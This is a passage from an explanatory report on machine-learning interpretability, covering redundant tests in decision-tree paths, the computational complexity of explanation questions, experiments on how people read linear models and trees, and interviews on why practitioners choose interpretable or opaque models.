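A case where only x₃ and x₅ are true passes through all five tests and ends at 1. To remove the unnecessary tests, a program lets each feature on the path vary in turn and checks whether the answer could change. The answer is still always 1 when x₁ is free, and then x₂ as well, so both can go. With x₃ also free, the case could end at 0, so x₃ has to stay. By the same check, x₄ can go and x₅ has to stay. The sufficient reason is that x₃ and x₅ are both true, and the other three tests were unnecessary.

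One of the three is the test on x₁ at the top of the tree. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, lists a sufficient reason for each of the tree's eight paths. Four of those reasons leave out x₁, so the test is unnecessary in half of the paths.

Each check in this procedure is a single pass through the tree, so the total running time is polynomial, which means that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. Izza and colleagues grew trees on 67 public data sets with two programs, IAI and ITI, and measured how often the problem occurred:

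| | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with at least one unnecessary feature | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Share of possible inputs that follow such a path | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Average time to remove the unnecessary features from a tree | 0.06 s | 0.29 s |

These are averages. In the worst trees, paths with unnecessary features covered 89% of possible inputs for IAI and 98% for ITI. IAI is designed specifically to produce interpretable trees, and its trees here had at most six levels. In a much deeper ITI tree for diagnosing thyroid disease, one path had 40 tests, though five or six features were enough.

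Izza and colleagues then checked 24 example trees from textbooks and research papers, and every one had at least one path with an unnecessary feature. In the published optimal sparse trees they examined, between 55% and 75% of the paths had an unnecessary feature. Such trees are optimal in accuracy and overall size, but individual paths can still be longer than their predictions require.

A different remedy is to replace the tree's layout with a logical formula. A tree for "x₁ or x₂" can test either feature first, and both versions always give the same answer. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) rewrites a tree as a formula that lists, as simply as possible, the combinations of conditions that lead to each answer. The combination that applies to a case then contains no unnecessary condition.

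### Whether the extra tests matter

A path that includes unnecessary features is still a correct record of what the model computed, and Marques-Silva accepts that such features do not make an explanation incorrect. He objects that they draw people's attention to things that don't matter and may make an explanation too long for a person to keep in mind. If extra features were harmless, he argues, listing all the features would be just as acceptable an explanation for every prediction.

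That argument works against the view that length never matters, which few people hold. A six-test path with two unnecessary tests is still short. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees "ought not be deemed interpretable", but only by assuming that interpretability means succinct explanations. A small tree is interpretable by Lipton's standard of simulatability, because anyone can follow the path and get the model's answer.

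The stronger objection is that people tend to read a path as a list of reasons. The referred patient's path records that the first nine signs were absent, and a doctor might take their absence as part of the case for referral, even though the presence of any one of them would also have led to a referral. A programmer looking for a fault in the tree needs the whole path, since the fault could be in any of the tests. The sufficient reason is more useful to a patient who wants to know why the model recommended a referral.

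Sufficient reasons have their own weakness, because the standard definition covers every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur. Suppose a lender's model approves people who are employed and over 16, and everyone who is employed is over 16. Employment is then enough in practice, but the standard definition also requires age because it considers employed children. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring constraints like this one can greatly increase the number of superfluous explanations. They propose definitions that account for constraints, though some make explanations harder to compute.

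The path through a tree is at least always sufficient for the prediction. This isn't true of the rules in a decision list, another supposedly readable model, which tries if-then rules in order and uses the first that applies. Marques-Silva gives an example in which the second rule is "if x₂, x₄ and x₆, then 0". Those three conditions don't guarantee 0, because the first rule could have applied instead and given 1. For the input in the example, a correct sufficient reason is that x₃ is false and x₄ and x₆ are true. The rule the model used omits x₃, which this explanation needs, and includes x₂, which it doesn't.

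### Two ways of grasping a model

Räz looked for what makes linear models and small trees understandable and found no mathematical property that explains both. A linear function is smooth and keeps moving in one direction as a feature increases, while a tree's output jumps at its thresholds and may rise and then fall. The only functions in both families are constants, which give everyone the same prediction.

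He concludes that people understand a linear model from the bottom up but have to understand a tree from the top down. A coefficient in a linear model applies equally to every case, so anyone who knows how the model behaves around one case knows how it behaves around all of them. With a tree, a reader first sees how the tests divide the cases into groups and then looks at the prediction for each group. Knowing the prediction for one group doesn't help the reader work out the prediction for another.

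The loan tree is easier to follow than the loan formula for a single applicant, but harder to generalise from. A reader who has worked out one applicant's score with the formula can correctly predict how $100 more debt would change anyone's log odds. In the tree, $100 more debt changes nothing for someone who owes $1,000, but it raises the predicted risk for a student who owes $1,850 from 10% to 60%.

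A tree also becomes harder to read as it grows, and with more training data it can keep growing for as long as there are cases to separate. A linear model with three features has three coefficients however much data it is trained on. But a small tree can be easy to understand even if the data have thousands of features, since the reader can ignore any feature it never tests. The same is true of a linear model with mostly zero coefficients.

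Some models, such as multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), combine the approaches of trees and linear models. MARS searches for the best feature and threshold at each step, as a tree does, but it adds up terms with coefficients, as a linear model does. A term such as max(0, balance − 1,400) is zero up to the threshold and then rises in a straight line. MARS can also multiply terms together to capture interactions, which makes it more flexible but harder to read. Pruning penalises both extra terms and extra thresholds, and Räz points out that no theory determines how to balance these two kinds of simplicity.

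### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how much computation it takes to answer several questions someone might ask about a prediction, for each class of model. This let them compare models without relying on human judgement. For a given question, they count one class as more interpretable than another if the question is fundamentally easier to answer for it. They assume that all features and outputs are yes or no.

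The tree above can illustrate the questions, using the case where only x₃ and x₅ are true and the answer is 1:

- The smallest change that alters the answer is one feature, since making x₃ false leads to 0.
- The smallest sufficient reason has two features, x₃ and x₅.
- Counting completions means fixing some features and finding how many ways of filling in the rest lead to 1. With only x₃ fixed, 14 of the 16 possible completions do.

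Suppose a linear classifier computes the score 4a + 3b + 2c + d and outputs yes when the score is at least 5. If all four features are true, the score is 10. To find a smallest sufficient reason, a program fixes the features in order of their contribution, largest first, until the lowest possible score is at least 5. Fixing a guarantees a score of only 4, but fixing a and b guarantees 7, so these two are a smallest sufficient reason. This method always works for a linear classifier because each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the others. Finding the smallest change that turns the yes into a no is just as simple. Turning off a leaves 6, and turning off b as well leaves 3, so two changes are needed.

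This shortcut fails for trees because the value of fixing one feature can depend on which others are fixed. For example, suppose the rule is "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃", and all three are true. A tree that tests x₂ and then x₃ reaches yes without testing x₁. Neither feature can be dropped from that path's explanation, but x₁ alone would have been enough. Removing features one at a time therefore gives a sufficient reason that can't be shortened further but may not be the shortest. Finding the shortest is NP-complete for trees. In such problems, a proposed solution is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially longer as the problem grows.

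Counting completions, by contrast, is easier for a tree than for a linear classifier. A program can count a tree's completions by going through its endpoints. In the tree above, the first branch to 1 fixes only x₁, so it covers 16 of the 32 possible inputs. The other four branches to 1 add 4, 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 25. For the linear classifier, the program has to find how many combinations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 add up to at least 5. The answer is 9 out of 16, which is easy to check by hand. With 40 features, however, there are about a trillion combinations, and no known method is fast for all possible weights.

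Barceló and colleagues' results, with "fast" meaning polynomial time, were:

| Question | Trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters the answer | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Whether a given set is a sufficient reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of completions | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

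The column for trees covers a slightly wider class of models, in which branches can rejoin, but the hardness result also holds for ordinary trees. coNP contains problems in which a counterexample is quick to check. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that the counting problems in #P are harder still.

Every question is at least as hard to answer for neural networks as for trees or linear classifiers, which fits the common view that networks are less interpretable. Neither trees nor linear classifiers are easier overall. Linear classifiers and networks tie on counting, but exact counting becomes fast for linear classifiers whose weights are small whole numbers, and there is a fast way to approximate the count for any weights. Under standard assumptions, neither is true of neural networks.

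Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, and note that the ranking depends on the choice of questions. The definition also doesn't consider whether a person can follow the explanation. A linear classifier with 10,000 features counts as easy to interpret because a computer can quickly find its smallest sufficient reason, even if that reason contains 4,000 features. Experiments with human readers are a separate kind of evidence.

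### Ensembles of small models

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models by voting. It adds the Shapley value to the list of questions, assuming that the features are independent. All five questions are hard for ensembles of trees and for ensembles of linear classifiers, even if every model is below some small fixed size, so replacing the deep trees in a large ensemble with tiny ones doesn't avoid the problem.

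Reducing the number of trees does help. Each input follows one path in every tree, so a program can examine the possible combinations of paths. Three trees with ten endpoints each have at most 1,000 combinations. For Pratama and Tseng's largest loan ensemble, the limit has 1,205 digits. For any fixed number of trees, four of the five questions can be answered in polynomial time. The fifth, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is hard even for a single tree.

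With linear classifiers, by contrast, combining just two can make it hard to find the smallest change that flips a prediction or to check a sufficient reason, though both tasks are easy for a single classifier. One classifier can test whether a selection of numbers adds up to at least 100, and another whether it adds up to at most 100. Both output yes only if the total is exactly 100, and deciding whether such a selection exists is an NP-complete problem.

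Bassan and colleagues suggest that analysts who care about explanations should prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. This makes sense if a program will produce the explanations, but it may be poor advice if people will read the trees, since a program can process two trees of 1,000 endpoints each far more easily than a person can.

All these results concern the worst case. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, warns against assuming that a problem that is hard in theory must be hard in practice. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems such as scheduling, can take exponential time but rarely does. Programs for solving logical formulas have improved enormously over the past two decades, and researchers have used them to compute sufficient reasons for random forests and boosted trees. These methods were still too slow for large neural networks when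 he wrote.

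## Whether people understand interpretable models better

The complexity results above concern what a computer can work out about a model, but finding out what people gain from reading one takes experiments. Reading a model might help someone predict its output, judge when to follow it, or notice when it is wrong. One of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others, since someone who can calculate a formula's output exactly may not know whether that output is right.

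### The apartment experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested all three abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They published their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. The model had either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions.

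The researchers built the two models to give the same predictions, to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the test apartments. Every participant also saw all eight facts about each apartment, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the model was presented. In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then went through twelve new ones, guessing what the model would predict, seeing its prediction, and giving their own estimate of the price. The first ten were ordinary apartments, with these average results:

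| | 2 features, coefficients shown | 8 features, coefficients shown | 2 features, coefficients hidden | 8 features, coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
| Gap between own estimate and the model's prediction | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |
| Error in own estimate of the price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 |

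### Predicting the model's output

People predicted the model's output much better when they could see its coefficients, provided there were only two. When there were eight, people who saw them did worse than people who didn't. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, which showed 750 new people prices cut to a tenth, close to typical US levels. A patient person could work out an eight-term sum by hand, so the model arguably meets Lipton's standard of simulatability, but most participants evidently didn't do the calculation.

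In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six attributes, then gave 340 people either a small decision tree or a set of linear weights that approximated the network. With the tree on screen, people predicted the network's answer correctly 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wine, where guessing would score 50%. With the tree hidden, both figures fell to 64%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. People who had studied the weights scored 72% on wine from memory. On mushrooms they scored only 66% even with the weights in view, perhaps because the mushroom data were less linear.

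This fits Räz's point that a coefficient applies to every case, while people have to grasp a tree from the top down. Rawshan and colleagues asked people to flip the network's answer by changing one attribute. On wine, people given weights succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 27% for people given trees, even though a tree shows its thresholds, which might seem to make it the better guide to changing an outcome. On mushrooms, there was no significant difference. The results exclude another 300 recruits who failed a simple comprehension test before the experiment began.

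People can also learn to predict a model whose rule they have never seen. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as a person would, and 54% of the time otherwise. The predictable algorithms included one that used a deep learning model to rank posts by toxicity, while the unpredictable ones included one that ranked posts by the share of commas in their punctuation.

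A rule about commas is easy to follow once somebody explains it. Participants who described their algorithm's rule completely correctly then predicted 97.5% of its choices, but very few people worked out an unfamiliar rule from examples. Reading a model is therefore most useful when its rule is hard to guess.

### Knowing when to follow the model

The model's estimates for the ordinary apartments were better than the participants' own, so people would have done best to copy it. A comparison group without a model was off by $331,000 on average, about $100,000 more than the others. Having a model clearly helped, but seeing how it worked did not. People who saw the two coefficients followed the predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, although they expressed slightly more confidence in them. (The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.)

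A small gap between a person's estimate and the model's could mean that the person followed the model or that they already agreed with it. In the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore asked 1,000 people for an estimate before and after they saw the prediction, and calculated the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

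Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and revises to $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.25. The weights also did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with visible coefficients and the hidden eight-feature model. People gave no more weight to the same predictions when the researchers attributed them to a human expert.

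Other experiments are more favourable to explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports on experts doing tasks from their own fields. In a manufacturing task, their median error rate was five times lower with an explained system than with a black box. Unlike most people who price apartments online, these experts could check an explanation against what they knew about the work.

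In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found that AI assistance improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation. They call this comparison exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. They also excluded simple predictive models.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

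Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ended their first experiment with two apartments chosen because the model would overprice them. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, and one apartment had two bathrooms but only one bedroom, while the other had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The researchers expected people who could see the model's coefficients to catch these mistakes more often. Instead, those people gave estimates closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who saw no coefficients did, and their estimates for the two-bathroom apartment were less accurate. The second experiment gave the same result, but the difference disappeared in the third.

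The researchers suggested two causes. One was anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little. In the first two experiments, each person's guess at the model's prediction stayed on screen while they estimated the price. People who could see the model's two coefficients could work out its inflated prediction, while people who couldn't see them wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed lower. The other suggested cause was information overload. The coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people had already estimated every price before they saw the model, so they had probably looked at each apartment more carefully.

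The fourth experiment tested this explanation on 800 people, using only the two-feature model. It left out the guessing step, and half the participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual layout. For the three-bathroom apartment, the average estimates were:

| | Coefficients shown | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

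Showing people the coefficients still did harm without the guessing step, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole cause. The warning removed the difference, as we would expect if people had overlooked the layout. But nobody recorded what participants were looking at, so overload is still only an inference.

The coefficients did help the researchers, who saw from them that the model overvalued bathrooms and used this to design some of the odd apartments. People read a model differently when they are looking for its faults than when they are using it to estimate a price.

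Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave people a task closer to finding a model's faults. They deliberately trained an additive model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so that some of its curves were implausible. One, for example, showed demand rising in high winds. They told 42 participants that the model was imperfect, showed them its curves, and gave them feedback on 16 practice cases, half of which the model got badly wrong. On new cases, participants were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model.

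It is less clear that they understood the model. They answered 48% of the questions about its curves correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and located its worst errors 33% of the time, compared with 17%. The experiment had no comparison group without the curves, so they may have beaten the model by using the feedback and common sense about cycling. A chatbot that answered questions about the model helped no more than a page of written guidance.

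### Data scientists and over-trust

Professionals might be expected to read models more critically. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model and its curves, and five had a boosted ensemble with SHAP plots. The researchers had built four problems into the census data behind the models, and they added two questions with a catch. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion:

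| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Three names for the same kind of federal job | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today | 10 of 11 |
| How to improve the model on the basis of only 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

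The false ages produced a visible spike at 38 in the additive model's age curve. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The spike correctly explained the model, but the participant took it as an explanation of the world. Others trusted the tools because many people use them, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

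Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. They asked what the score axis in each kind of plot represented. Only 5.6% described it accurately for plots of a single prediction, and 1.9% for plots of a single feature's effect. About half got it wrong altogether, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction. About two-thirds still rated the model as ready for use.

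For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use. One of them justified the scrambled plot by citing the person's education, full-time job and marriage. Another participant, who saw the correct plots, reasoned that widowed people earn more because they are likely to inherit. People seem able to explain almost any pattern in a model with a story about the world.

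The additive model did have advantages over SHAP. Its users read values off the plots more accurately and with less mental effort, and they lost more confidence in the model when the names were scrambled. People with longer experience of machine learning also read the plots better and were more reluctant to deploy the model, although Kaur and colleagues did not preregister that analysis.

People trust explanations so readily that asking which ones they like is a poor test of understanding. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, showed 32 clinicians four kinds of explanation for a predicted risk of death. The most popular was a list of reasons written by a language model, although a different model had made the prediction.

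### Equally accurate models that look different

A reader of an additive model usually sees one set of curves, though many others might have predicted just as well. A Rashomon set is all the models of a given class that predict about equally well on the same data. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained 92 additive models of bicycle rentals, each accounting for at least 83% of the variation. Some left out wind speed or the day of the week. Some had coarse, stepped curves and others finely detailed ones, and some forced the temperature curve to only rise or only fall.

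A manager could therefore see a detailed wind curve, a simple one or none, depending on settings that hardly affect accuracy. These settings may also affect how hard the model is to read. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) proposes measures of a curve's visual complexity and compares them with the mental effort people report.

Rosenberger and colleagues had 53 people rate a series of these models for helpfulness while a program searched for the one that suited each person. The program chose 44 different models, which the researchers take as evidence that people need different things from an interpretable model. That number is weak evidence, since giving each person one of the 92 models at random would produce about 40 different ones on average. The ratings are better evidence, because many people consistently liked or disliked a given setting. But people drew no better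 conclusions from the model chosen for them than 55 other people drew from a randomly assigned one. Both groups averaged about 1.9 points out of 6, and most of their conclusions only described the plots.

### The effect of practice

Most of these participants had used their model for about an hour. A loan officer who has used the same scoring formula for ten years may have learned which applicants it scores inaccurately, but might have learned as much about an opaque model by seeing which loans went bad. A fair test would therefore have to follow users of both kinds of model for months or years. Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. and Kaur et al. both say that longer studies might give different results.

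Even short-term learning has had little attention. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found only ten studies that gave participants performance feedback during the main task.

A small trial that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran while designing their third experiment suggests that people might learn to apply a simple model themselves through practice. For each apartment, people estimated the price, saw the model and its prediction, and then revised their estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula made first estimates closer to the model's than other people did. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the coefficients and begun using them. Doing so would improve their estimates for ordinary apartments but would also lead them to overvalue bathrooms.

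## How practitioners choose between interpretable and opaque models

In those experiments, researchers gave people a model and measured what they did with it. In a bank or hospital, someone first has to choose the model. They consider how well people will be able to read it, but also whether it predicts well enough, whether it will get approval, whether colleagues will use it and what it will cost. The evidence comes from interviews and one small survey, so it shows what reasons people give but not how common each reason is.

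### Accuracy and compliance first

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025 and asked each to rank five factors: accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. They concluded that accuracy and compliance are preconditions, and that a system lacking either is a liability however easy it is to understand. Ease of understanding then decides whether people adopt the system, while cost and speed limit what is practical.

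Evite and colleagues used the ranking to prompt discussion and did not analyze it statistically, so this order is their interpretation of the reasons people gave. Some people ranked compliance low because they took it for granted, so a factor with a low rank could still be a firm requirement. One bank's project manager saw accuracy as secondary because the models the bank was allowed to use already performed predictably.

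Some of the answers were not about choosing between interpretable and opaque models. Accuracy meant few errors and stable performance for a credit model, but for an assistant built on a language model it meant that responses matched the source documents. Nobody yet knows how to build an interpretable model that could do the assistant's job.

Accuracy is also the main argument for opaque models. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners, most of them in Germany. Seven said that making a system more explainable often reduces its accuracy, and one of them said, "we have to scale down to make it explainable." Habiba and colleagues did not measure the effect on accuracy, so these answers show only what practitioners believe.

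### Legal duties

A legal duty to be explainable could mean giving reasons for a decision or using a model that people can read. None of the main American and European rules requires an interpretable model:

| Rule | Reasons for the person affected | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | required after a credit denial | not required |
| Bank guidance on model risk, April 2026 (US) | not covered | not required |
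| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | required for automated decisions with serious effects | not required |
| AI Act (EU) | required for serious decisions that rely on high-risk systems | not required |

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the rejection. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) quotes a 2022 statement by Rohit Chopra, then director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, that lenders must give these reasons even if they use an algorithm they don't understand. Zhong and colleagues infer that the reasons must be completely faithful, meaning they reveal the reasoning the model actually used. They also write that fields such as finance generally require interpretable models, but the Act doesn't require lenders to use one.

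The Act does make an opaque model riskier to use. A lender using the loan formula from the start of this report can get the reasons by arithmetic, but a lender using a boosted ensemble has to get them from a post-hoc method and is responsible if they are wrong.

American bank regulators have separate guidance, which is more concerned with losses to the bank than with the rights of applicants. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the current version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), on 17 April 2026. It replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

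The regulators treat complexity as a source of risk and expect more rigorous testing of complex models. They suggest that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than examining the underlying theory. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank for ignoring it alone, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

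The guidance covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules without such theory. The fitted loan formula would probably count as a model, while a hand-written rule to refuse anyone with three late payments would not. The guidance also excludes generative AI.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest automated decisions that seriously affect them, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer who failed an automated credit check for a phone contract. It held that such customers are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check used their data. A complex formula is not enough, so a lender can't meet this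 duty just by publishing its model's coefficients.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision. Systems that score individuals' creditworthiness generally count as high-risk. The EU is phasing in the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Two of the people Evite and colleagues interviewed, both from the same bank, said that the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Banking Authority don't allow opaque models, such as neural networks or complex boosted ensembles, in decision-making. The July 2025 revision of the ECB's guide to internal models contains no such ban. Under its section on machine learning, banks should make sure that these models are explainable and that their performance justifies their complexity. The guide covers models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold, so supervisors could be stricter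 about other uses. Approval may also be so hard to get that the effect is close to a ban.

### Approval and debugging

People who approve models can demand more than the law requires. A consultant who certifies AI systems told Evite and colleagues that a financial system without explainability would not get approval. They also cite earlier research in which financial organisations worried that a more complex model would take the supervisor a long time to approve.

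Practitioners faced these demands before language models were in wide use. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies. A data engineer at a major bank described having to convince the model risk officer that a model was necessary and would not be biased. In heavily regulated industries, some model builders and auditors wrote a document together early in the project to explain what each feature meant and why using it carried no legal risk.

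That document is easier to write for a model with a few meaningful features. But a boosted ensemble with the same features would need much the same document, so this kind of approval doesn't necessarily favour an interpretable model.

Practitioners also often want to see how a model works so that they can debug it. Three of the 14 people Habiba and colleagues interviewed described explanations as a debugging tool. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups and other organisations with limited resources. One of them, at a small real estate company, had stopped using other companies' proprietary models because they were hard to inspect when something went wrong.

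An interpretable model helps with debugging only if the fault is in the model. A data scientist told Hong and colleagues about a problem that may have come from reusing old settings. The hardest part was working out whether the model or the surrounding software had caused it.

Practitioners with opaque models often use LIME or SHAP to explain them, but many of those Hong and colleagues interviewed were uneasy about such methods. One, who worked in finance, found that LIME's results varied widely between runs. SHAP was consistent, but the same person wouldn't call it good enough.

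### Acceptance by colleagues

Even after a model is approved, its intended users have to want to use it. A data scientist working on a model for intensive care told Hong and colleagues that doctors would never want to use a model that nobody had explained to them. The data scientist added that even explaining the prediction might not be enough, because doctors would rather know what they could change about the patient. Telling them that would require an explanation of what affects the patient's condition, not just of how the model reached its prediction.

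Evite and colleagues interviewed a developer who had worked on an opaque credit model for a bank in Asia. The model used unconventional features, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app and used cash machines. Colleagues on the business side didn't understand the team's SHAP plots because they were "so used to the regression coefficients". The developer sorted the relationships by hand into linear, inverse and complex ones to fit the way these colleagues thought. After the bank started using the model, its credit card base grew by 40%, which brought in about $5 million in transactions.

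These figures come from one developer and don't show how much the opaque model contributed. The project combined a new kind of model with new features, and a logistic regression using the same app and cash machine data might also have found many of the new customers. A fair test would compare the two models on the same applicants and count later defaults as well as new cards. (The developer did say that the bank had stayed within the level of risk it was willing to accept.)

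The colleagues' preference for coefficients doesn't show that they knew how much a coefficient depends on the other features in the model. They may have wanted a familiar format more than an interpretable model.

Other practitioners had similar trouble with post-hoc explanations. Ten of the 14 people Habiba and colleagues interviewed said that communicating with non-technical people was a challenge. A consulting firm told Hopkins and Booth that it used Shapley values to gain customers' trust. The firm said it had to design a custom interface for each type of data, and customers still didn't know how to interpret the values.

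One person Evite and colleagues interviewed now uses language models to put Shapley values into plain words. Another warned that a language model's explanation may have little to do with the actual input, and said people have to keep checking.

### Habit, cost and speed

Practitioners' own habits also affect which methods they use. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Eighteen had used an interpretable model, and nine of those had used nothing else. The other 34 people had used post-hoc methods, in some cases alongside an interpretable model:

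| | Used post-hoc methods (34 people) | Used only interpretable models (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 5 |
| Chose it because it was popular | 16 | 4 |
| Chose it because it had rigorous research behind it | 10 | 6 |
| Wanted to understand patterns in the data | 20 | 8 |
| Wanted to comply with regulations | 3 | 1 |
| Had trouble with computing resources or data | 10 | 0 |
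| Said the method helped significantly | 15 | 7 |

About half of each group chose a method because it was easy to implement, and nearly half because it was popular. People who used only interpretable models were more likely to cite rigorous research and to be very satisfied, but nine people are too few to show much. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

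Only four of the 43 survey respondents named compliance as a goal, although the finance professionals treated it as a precondition. Two-thirds of the respondents worked in academia and only about a fifth in industry, so many may never have needed a regulator's approval. The most common goal, which 28 named, was to understand patterns in the data, so these respondents were at least partly interested in something beyond the model.

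The four interview studies covered 73 people in total, and all four recruited partly through referrals and the researchers' contacts. People who agree to an interview about explainability probably care about it more than most. Hopkins and Booth asked about machine learning practice in general and found that many people were fairly indifferent to explanations.

Six of Hopkins and Booth's 17 interviewees were comfortable with opaque models when they thought the risk of harm was low. Several believed they could learn enough by trying different inputs and looking at the outputs. One, at a healthcare diagnostics company, called the model's blind spots low risk because a bad outcome would mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth point out that the patient might not consider that low risk.

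If users need explanations, the effort of producing them can be a reason to avoid an opaque model. A developer told Evite and colleagues that finding counterfactual explanations for a big model takes "a very expensive search". For the loan formula, the same task takes a few lines of algebra. But a company that doesn't need explanations avoids this work, and it can build a boosted ensemble quickly with standard software.

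How much speed matters depends on the job. One project manager was happy to run a task overnight, while another at the same bank said that nobody would use a tool that took an hour. Both a short formula and a boosted ensemble can usually score a loan applicant in well under a second, so speed matters more when choosing an explanation method than when choosing a model.

### Keeping the model secret

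Nine of the people Habiba and colleagues interviewed said explanations could conflict with security or privacy, compared with seven who mentioned accuracy. One gave the example of car insurance, where fraudsters can learn what to avoid if the insurer explains in detail why a claim looked fraudulent. This is a reason to tell claimants less, but not necessarily to use an opaque model, since the insurer's investigators could read a decision tree that claimants never see.

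Fear of copying is a stronger reason to choose an opaque model. The loan formula has only four unknown numbers, a constant and three coefficients. Anyone who obtained exact risk estimates for four suitably different applicants could convert them to log odds and solve for all four numbers. A lender that answers only yes or no reveals less with each answer, but a competitor could submit many invented applications and train a copy on the answers. An explanation makes this easier because it reveals the decision for a whole group of applicants. Zhong and colleagues argue that companies may avoid interpretable models for this reason, but they don't report how many do.

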